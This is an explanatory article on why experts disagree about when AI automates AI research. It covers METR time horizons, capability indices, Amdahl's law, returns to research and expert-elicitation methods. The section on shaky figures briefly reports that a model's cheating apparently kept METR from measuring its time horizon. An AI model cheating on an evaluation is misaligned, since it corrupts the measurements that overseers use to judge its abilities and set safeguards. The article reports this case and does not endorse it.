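# Expert disagreement over the thresholds at which AI automates AI research, and how to resolve it

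## What is a threshold for AI research automation?

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI. It ranges from a coding assistant that saves an engineer an afternoon to a company that builds its next model with no human involvement. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, or of AI's effect on research, that should trigger a consequence such as a stricter safeguard. Experts disagree about where the important thresholds lie and whether current models have crossed them, even when they look at the same test results.

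Companies have tied safety commitments to these thresholds. In late 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven progress, while Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had probably already crossed it. Forecasts also depend on these thresholds. Largely because of one new estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to 2027 and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

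### What AI researchers do, and how much of it AI can do

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. Many people do some of both.

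AI has progressed much further in engineering than in the other parts of AI research. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks in four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then thinking of experiments worth running, and choosing a research direction at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. Full automation requires both, so evidence is scarcest for the tasks that matter most, and they warn that it may stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

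OpenAI describes degrees of automation with job titles. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues set a much higher bar with their "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company has one when it would rather use AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI.

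Job titles like these don't specify a success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published two months after the announcement about the intern. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed about 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The announcement and the figures can both be true, because the intern works under direction and these agents worked alone. But a reader who knew only the job title would probably have guessed a higher success rate.

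### Scores, replacement and acceleration

Much of the confusion about thresholds comes from conflating three quantities. The first is a test score, which measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks under test conditions. The second is the ability to replace a researcher, meaning that a lab could remove the person and lose nothing. The third is acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI progress is than in a stated earlier period.

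A high score doesn't show that a model can replace human researchers, because test tasks are neater than jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete, and its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a result of eight hours is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the project could do in that time than to eight hours of a professional's ordinary work.

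You also can't infer how much progress accelerates from how much labour AI replaces. If AI lets every researcher in a lab do the work of two, progress will usually less than double, because the lab still has the same number of chips and its big training runs still take as many weeks. Labour uplift is the number of times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get done what they now do with it, and Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much more significant than a 1.7-fold labour uplift. OpenAI similarly concedes that although its researchers write more code and run more experiments, the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as much as those counts. Test scores are no easier to convert into a speed-up. METR (2026) explained in a January note that the conversion requires knowing how long people spend prompting a model, waiting for it, checking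 its output and writing code by hand, which takes something like screen recordings to find out.

A company can also cross a threshold for acceleration while still well short of one for replacement. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had not replaced its researchers.

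### A threshold is a conditional claim

A claim about a threshold combines these quantities in the form "if a model reaches score x, then with probability p AI progress will run at least k times faster." It also needs a deadline and a baseline, which people often leave out. For example, someone might claim that if a model can do month-long software tasks, there is a 60% chance that AI progress over the following year will run at least three times as fast as it did in 2023.

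Experts can disagree about x, p or k. Some will think month-long tasks are far too low a bar and want year-long ones, or will doubt that the test measures month-long tasks at all. Those are disputes about x. Others will accept the test and the speed-up but put the chance at 5%, which is a dispute about p. Disputes about k are the easiest to miss, because two people may both be 90% sure that AI will "speed up research" when one means by a factor of 1.3 and the other by a factor of 10.

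Comparing one person's p with another's also makes little sense unless both refer to the same k. An expert might give an 80% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, 30% to at least 3 times and 5% to at least 10 times. That expert's opinion is the whole curve, and a headline that quotes one point could make them look like an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which point it quotes.

Researchers have tried to deal with such disagreements through methods such as structured questioning of experts, conditional forecasts, joint projects between opponents and direct measurement of research speed. These methods may bring experts to the same answer, or may only put the dispute in a form that later events can settle. Participants in the Georgetown workshop doubted that the methods would bring agreement, because each camp could use its assumptions to explain away awkward data.

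### Time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most benchmarks give a percentage, and it's hard to know what 70% on an exam implies for a research lab. METR's time horizon is measured in hours instead, which is largely why it appears in nearly every argument about automation.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable time, a researcher estimates one. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) set out in a March analysis, which simplifies to the line below, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t is

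P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR estimated roughly these horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

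So people who agree about AI can still differ by a factor of ten on x if some use the 50% horizon and others the 80% horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. At the 50% horizon, a model's chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

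Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't equally hard at every length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely more difficult than those that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

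Horizons measured on test tasks may not carry over to actual research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is roughly right, two people who quote "the 80% horizon" may mean very different things, depending on whether it was measured on benchmarks or in real work.

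### Why the figures for the best models are shaky

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was close to the top of what the test could measure. Even after enlarging its task suite in January, METR found relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). With so few failures, the position of the curve depends on a handful of long tasks and on statistical choices.

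METR's March analysis changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on short tasks and could fall more steeply. Errors in the human completion times also make the horizon less reliable. Some of these times are researchers' estimates, which fell within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time.

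RE-Bench shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon. It is a small benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, most of which involve optimising something, and METR's suite includes five of them. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involves training a small chat model by trial and error, and from 25% to 86% on one about how performance changes with scale. METR thought the scores were legitimate. When it removed the publicly available tasks, including RE-Bench, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. But the RE-Bench tasks are the ones in the suite that most resemble AI research, so the lower figure isn't obviously the better guide to automation.

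In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating by the model. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete jobs that would take a person about five working days. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time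 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports extrapolating the trend, but is less useful for judging whether a model has reached a threshold, which depends on that model's current horizon.

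### Capabilities indices and effective compute

One way to get around the ceiling of a single test is to use a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, and the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output.

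*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) builds a similar index for mathematics using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the chance rises the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. The method can therefore place a model that has taken only hard tests on the same scale as one that has taken only easy tests, provided that enough other models link the two sets of tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI.

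A point on such a scale has no meaning outside it, so nobody can say how many researchers a ten-point gain would replace. An index can show whether scores are rising faster than before, though. Epoch AI found strong evidence of this in three of its four measures, with models that reason step by step before answering improving about two to three times as fast as models without this ability. But this acceleration came with a new kind of model and doesn't show that AI was doing the research. An acceleration threshold for AI research automation therefore has to include some judgment about what caused the acceleration.

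Effective compute measures progress in methods more directly. It is the computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. According to Toner and colleagues, some companies track it by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors during training. If a new method reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute, each unit of compute counts as four. A lab could track whether that multiplier grows faster once AI does more of the research, though this would miss progress that training loss doesn't capture.

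### Scoring a probability

The remaining letter, p, needs a different kind of test, because a probability of 20% isn't wrong just because the event happens. One can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% probability should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone isn't enough. Somebody who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

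The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish one case from another. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.2 scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.2 and reports it has an expected score of 0.16 (a fifth of 0.64 plus four fifths of 0.04). Reporting 0.05 to sound decisive worsens the expected score to about 0.18. A claim about a threshold, though, can be scored only if its condition comes true. If no model ever reaches x, nobody finds out whose p was better, and if one does, a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster was right or just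 lucky.

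## Why do experts read the same test scores so differently?

Researchers can disagree about what it would mean for AI to pass the same test task. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, showed eight AI researchers tasks from tests then in development. In one task, an AI would replace an existing model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation. It would then retrain the model a little and measure the result. One researcher thought an AI capable of this would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

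Both answers are reasonable. The first researcher had spent at least a month building different kinds of sparse attention, while the second thought this coding wasn't very complicated. Each was generalising from their own job, and we can't tell from a test score whose job is more typical.

### How far apart the experts are

Two of Owen's eight researchers expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected better coding assistants with only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between.

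Six of the eight experts thought that AI able to pass the tests would automate a significant part of AI research, and six doubted that AI would pass them soon. So in 2024 they mostly disagreed about dates. OpenAI's figures for what its agents can now do alone settle much of that disagreement, but they don't show how much such agents speed up research.

Researchers at companies and universities disagreed in a larger set of interviews from August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Seventeen of them described roughly the same path: AI gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Most researchers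 at the leading companies thought the path was clear, but several academics saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

Participants explained the split in several ways. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI faster and faster, eventually without human help) risks looking like a crackpot. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave academia for the labs, and that the labs have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true without settling who is right. Lab researchers have seen models that nobody else has seen, which is real evidence, but they are a self-selected group.

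The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. Anthropic's Claude also sorted the participants into categories from their transcripts.

The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and several participants mentioned METR's time horizon. One lab researcher said that if the trend held, you could predict when the horizon would reach 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. The five-day jobs in METR's November 2026 update are about 40 hours of work, so AI reached the milestone within about 14 months, yet experts still disagree. Sceptics have a fair reason to be unconvinced, because some participants had imagined 40-hour research projects, whereas METR's tasks have results that are easy to verify.

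Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the US public shows a similar pattern on a larger scale, although it doesn't compare experts with other experts. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff largely agreed in August 2026 about what AI could already do. They disagreed sharply about 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

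Among both the US public and Anthropic staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But the two groups had different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. So people who agree about what AI can do may still have seen very different amounts of labour uplift, and they probably extrapolate from what they have seen. The comparison is imperfect. Park notes that the public could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know".

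### How long a task must AI complete to replace programmers?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to forecast dates from time horizons. Its model's main milestone on the way to full automation is the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches the length that an automated coder would need.

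That required length is the x in a threshold claim. METR's data can't show what it is, because no company has yet replaced all its programmers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore describes the required length as a guess.

Two of the model's creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, guess differently. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a writer who appears to be Lifland attributes part of the difference to Kokotajlo's argument about "escape velocity". Kokotajlo thinks a shorter horizon could be enough, even though a company's longest software projects might take years, because an AI whose horizon is growing fast enough will be able to do the long tasks by the time it reaches them. The writer admits to not fully understanding this argument, and attributes much of the two men's remaining disagreement about dates to "vibes". When they extrapolate from coding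 agents, Kokotajlo feels that the automated coder will arrive in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer.

If the trend stays exponential, the required horizon matters less than you might expect. A tenfold disagreement about it amounts to 3.3 doublings, which take a year at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A hundredfold disagreement amounts to two years.

The shape of the trend matters much more. The time horizon grows faster and faster if each doubling is easier than the last, and levels off if each is harder. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls this could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The project's model has 33 parameters. METR's alternative has 8, which makes it easier to argue about, but someone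 still has to choose them.

In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland adjusted this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland's 10th percentile was 2027 and the 90th was 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The gap between the medians of these two forecasters, who have become known for disagreeing, was small compared with Lifland's own uncertainty.

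The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. New data had less to do with an earlier revision, between April and December 2025, when the group's median for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. The group says that better modelling of how AI speeds up research changed its views more than the new evidence did. If the same people can change their forecasts that much mostly by changing their model, it isn't surprising that people with different models disagree.

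### Four pictures of how automation unfolds

Toner and colleagues report that participants in the July 2025 CSET workshop at Georgetown easily talked past each other because they had different mental models of automation, and the report describes four of these models.

In the "explosion" picture, AI does a small part of the research at first and makes it perhaps 20% more productive. Better AI then takes over more of the work, and the boost grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate, but by then progress is so fast that they don't stay hard for long.

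The "fizzle" picture starts the same way, with AI taking over more and more of the research. But each further improvement takes so much extra effort that even a huge AI workforce can't keep up the pace. Capabilities level off even though research is highly automated.

A third picture takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a job limits the whole. In this picture, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't come up with whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress is faster than before but manageable, and humans stay closely involved.

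In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may move very fast, but humans remain central to it because their jobs keep changing.

A rising score on a coding benchmark fits all four pictures, and so does a lab's report that its engineers are getting more done. Toner and colleagues found that people can also fit apparently contrary evidence into the picture they already hold. In 2025, for example, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. To someone who expected slow progress, this suggested limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect performance to jump once that software improved.

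Someone who expects fast progress can point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, and argue that automating these will speed up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress can answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the harder tasks sooner and stall there.

These replies aren't unreasonable, and some of them will turn out to be correct. But people who can explain away every result can't also count results in their favour. Some evidence would separate the pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of hard-to-automate work after AI takes over their tasks, which would favour the expanding pie. But this evidence comes from inside companies and arrives late.

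### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

The arithmetic behind these pictures shows how small differences in assumptions become large differences in conclusions. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time that the work used to take, and does it s times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI works at unlimited speed, f/s becomes zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Automating 80% of the work then makes the job 5 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast. Two experts could agree that AI will do "nearly all" of AI research and still expect speed-ups that differ by a factor of four. If AI is only 10 times as fast as people, the two speed-ups drop to 3.6 and 6.9.

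The formula also shows how far apart Owen's two researchers were, even though both were imagining the same AI with the same perfect score. If AI automates 60% of someone's time, their work can go at most 2.5 times as fast. If it saves three days in a project of 60 working days, the work goes 1.05 times as fast.

The share f in this formula is easy to get wrong because it has to be a share of time. A company that reports that AI writes 90% of its code hasn't reported that AI does 90% of the work. The share also doesn't measure how important a task is. According to Owen, researchers' descriptions suggest that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging take much longer. This supports the case for a large speed-up, because AI could remove most of the hours without having any good ideas. But the formula then assumes that people can come up with good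 ideas as fast as AI can test them. If they can't, researchers will use the time they save to run worse experiments.

People who expect an intelligence explosion object that f, the share of the work AI does, won't stay at 80%. They're right, and Amdahl's law caps the speed-up only for a given f. But the amount of work AI can't do may also grow, which would reduce the speed-up. Suppose AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour project in no time, leaving 20. If researchers then find they need another 20 hours of work that AI can't do, the project takes 40 hours and the speed-up is 2.5 instead of 5. The extra work may well make the project better, so progress isn't necessarily half as fast.

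### Does progress speed itself up?

Amdahl's law describes one round of automation. Whether the gains compound depends on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Assume that AI does all the research and that computing power isn't a limit. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as much AI research labour. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Dividing the extra effort by the extra labour gives the change in how long each doubling takes:

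time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the extra labour exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. With r at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth just over 4. With r at 0.5 and the same first doubling, the second takes 24 months and the third 48.

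These are the explosion and the fizzle, and they look identical for the first 12 months. You couldn't tell from that year's test scores, however accurate, which one you were in. You would need to know how much research effort past improvements took, and whether future ones will follow the same pattern. r could also change over time, starting above 1 and falling below it as the easy discoveries run out.

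The most important quantity in the AI Futures Project's model is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when AI's research taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more chips or better coding. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for research taste, so it is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

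### Labour and computing power

AI research also needs chips to run experiments on. Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a formula like this one:

speed of progress ∝ L^a × C^(1−a)

L is research labour, C is computing power, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. Suppose AI multiplies a lab's research labour by ten while its supply of chips stays the same. Progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5) if a is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as fast (10^0.2) if a is 0.2.

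Suppose that a company has promised stricter safeguards once AI makes progress twice as fast. Two experts might agree on every benchmark score and on the tenfold uplift but disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold. The one who believes that a is 0.5 will conclude that it has, because a fourfold uplift would be enough to double the speed of progress, while the one who believes that a is 0.2 would want to see a 32-fold uplift. This is a practical concern, since METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice the historical rate.

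The value of a also affects how people explain an acceleration they all observe. If the lab triples its chips as well, progress is about 3.8 times as fast when a is 0.2. Someone who thinks a is this low attributes most of the acceleration to the chips, without being sceptical about AI progress in general. That attribution decides whether a threshold for acceleration caused by AI has been met.

Experts do not agree on the value of a. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues; some participants thought that engineering and scaling would solve the problem, and others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Lifland thinks a lab with a vast supply of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which would mean a higher a. But the formula may overstate what labour can do, because it implies that enough labour can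 make up for any shortage of chips. Some necessary experiments may take a month to run, however many brilliant AI researchers a lab has.

### The sceptics' case

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, by a factor of 33 in the comparison with OpenAI's internal horizons. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", and have written a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters. The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly.

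If horizons in real work are growing as fast as horizons on benchmarks, Naam's discount stays constant and delays AI only briefly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, AI would reach any given horizon in real work about a year and a half later than on benchmarks. But if open-ended work is different in kind, the factor of 33 will become 60 and then 100. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's chasm is a claim that the gap is growing, so their argument is a more serious challenge to fast timelines than Naam's. A company could test it by repeating the internal measurement every few months and comparing the two growth rates.

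People who expect fast progress also point to AI's track record. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as a series of supposed limitations being overcome. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI is about to hit a wall for the same reasons people gave in 2020. It's weaker evidence about open-ended research, because many of those limitations were on tasks with clear measures of success, which sceptics expect AI to master. METR failed to get a single useful evaluation design from models that can do a week's work, which suggests that the distinction between the two kinds of task is real, at least for now. Kokotajlo also takes two limitations seriously: AI's difficulty in learning continually on the job, and the large amount of data it needs to learn something new.

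Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI seems weaker inside AI companies than elsewhere. Toner and colleagues point out that lab researchers know their models' strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and that the labs build and test models with their own research tasks in mind. Competition also gives the labs a strong reason to automate quickly. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a great deal of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. Two people could therefore agree that AI research is about to be automated and still disagree about whether this would noticeably affect the rest of the world within a year.

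Much of the dispute within AI research is about whether AI can tell good ideas from bad ones. Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is checking ideas, since a model can produce any number of them. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones. Models, the student added, tend to learn what is typical in their data. A lab researcher, by contrast, argued that models had only recently become able to rank their own answers at all, and that once they do it well enough, human time will no longer limit progress.

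## How do structured methods for questioning experts work?

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a report for the RAND Corporation, describes three problems that tend to arise when experts argue in a room until they agree. Whoever talks most sways the group, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the participants instead of helping to answer the question. People also give up their own opinions under pressure to conform. In a discussion of AI timelines, for example, a graduate student may not want to tell a lab's chief scientist, in front of everyone, that the lab's forecast is absurd.

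Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. It is designed to prevent these problems and some that affect experts working alone. Hemming and Burgman (2018) point out in *Who to Trust?* that experts anchor on the information in front of them, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and often aren't used to putting their knowledge into numbers. Choosing the single best expert doesn't solve this, because years of experience, self-ratings and colleagues' recommendations don't predict who will do well on uncertain questions.

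### Delphi

Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer introduced the core of the Delphi method in 1953. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, which might ask when a company will first have an automated coder. The experts answer alone. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters), and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, the median of the last answers becomes the group's answer.

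Anonymity is meant to stop dominant people from having too much influence, and the summary keeps out irrelevant talk. Because the group's answer is a median, the group can reach one without anyone giving in. Dalkey notes that opinions may still differ widely at the end.

One simple mathematical argument for using the median is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the experts' answers are. If the truth is above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median is further away. This guarantee is weak, because if most of the experts have misread METR's time horizons in the same way, the median will contain the same mistake.

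Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that Delphi answers usually converge, mainly between the first and second rounds. But people can converge because they have learned something or because they don't like being the odd one out. In RAND's experiments, students estimated things like the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. How much they changed their answers depended on how far their first answer was from both the group's median and the truth. With a question about AI in 2035, the organiser can't measure the distance from the truth, so a narrower spread is only weak evidence that the experts have learned anything. An expert who hears that the median answer is 2031 doesn't learn why others disagree.

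### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) brings discussion back, but puts it between two rounds of private estimates. Organisers first recruit a varied group, since they can't tell in advance who will be accurate. The experts investigate the questions, clarify what the questions mean, and privately give estimates. They then see everyone's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to think of reasons they might be wrong. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

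For quantities, the organisers usually ask for four numbers: a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The last number is there because people are less overconfident when they have to choose their own level of confidence. To compare experts, the organisers then stretch or shrink everyone's range to the same level, often 80%:

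adjusted bound = best estimate + (stated bound − best estimate) × 80 / stated confidence

Suppose an expert thinks AI will reach some time horizon in 8 months, gives a range of 5 to 14 months, and is 60% confident in that range. The adjusted range is 4 to 16 months. The expert sees the adjusted range before the second round and can change it if it looks wrong.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the whole procedure remotely in about five weeks, using questions about the Great Barrier Reef. It began with a teleconference on 1 March 2016. Seventy-six people completed the first round over the next two weeks, discussed the results by email for ten days, and had until 4 April to revise their answers. Fifty-eight stayed to the end, and 45 of them changed at least one estimate.

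Some of the changes had little to do with deep disagreements about reefs. One participant had estimated the density of starfish at 60 per survey and corrected this to 0.6 after looking at the data again. Another had been wrong about where the reef was. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the organisers had worked hard on the wording, and the ambiguity seems to have caused much of the variation in the answers.

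Disputes about AI research automation contain plenty of this kind of confusion. Owen's two researchers, who disagreed about the sparse-attention task, would probably have discovered within minutes of talking that they were thinking of different jobs. Discussion could remove that part of their disagreement. It is less likely to settle whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI can produce them, and the organisers don't press participants to agree. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of national security, AI and human enhancement, 33 participants used IDEA to score possible developments. The organisers wanted participants to agree on what technical terms meant, but otherwise did not seek consensus.

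### SHELF

Sometimes a decision-maker needs one probability distribution, but averaging the experts' distributions can produce one that nobody believes. Suppose one expert is confident that AI will replace a lab's programmers between 2027 and 2029, and another is confident it will happen between 2040 and 2050. The average of their distributions has two humps and a mean in the 2030s, when neither expects it to happen. Multiplying the distributions together can be worse. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports that this can put most of the probability in the gap between the experts, and that it produces no distribution if their ranges don't overlap at all.

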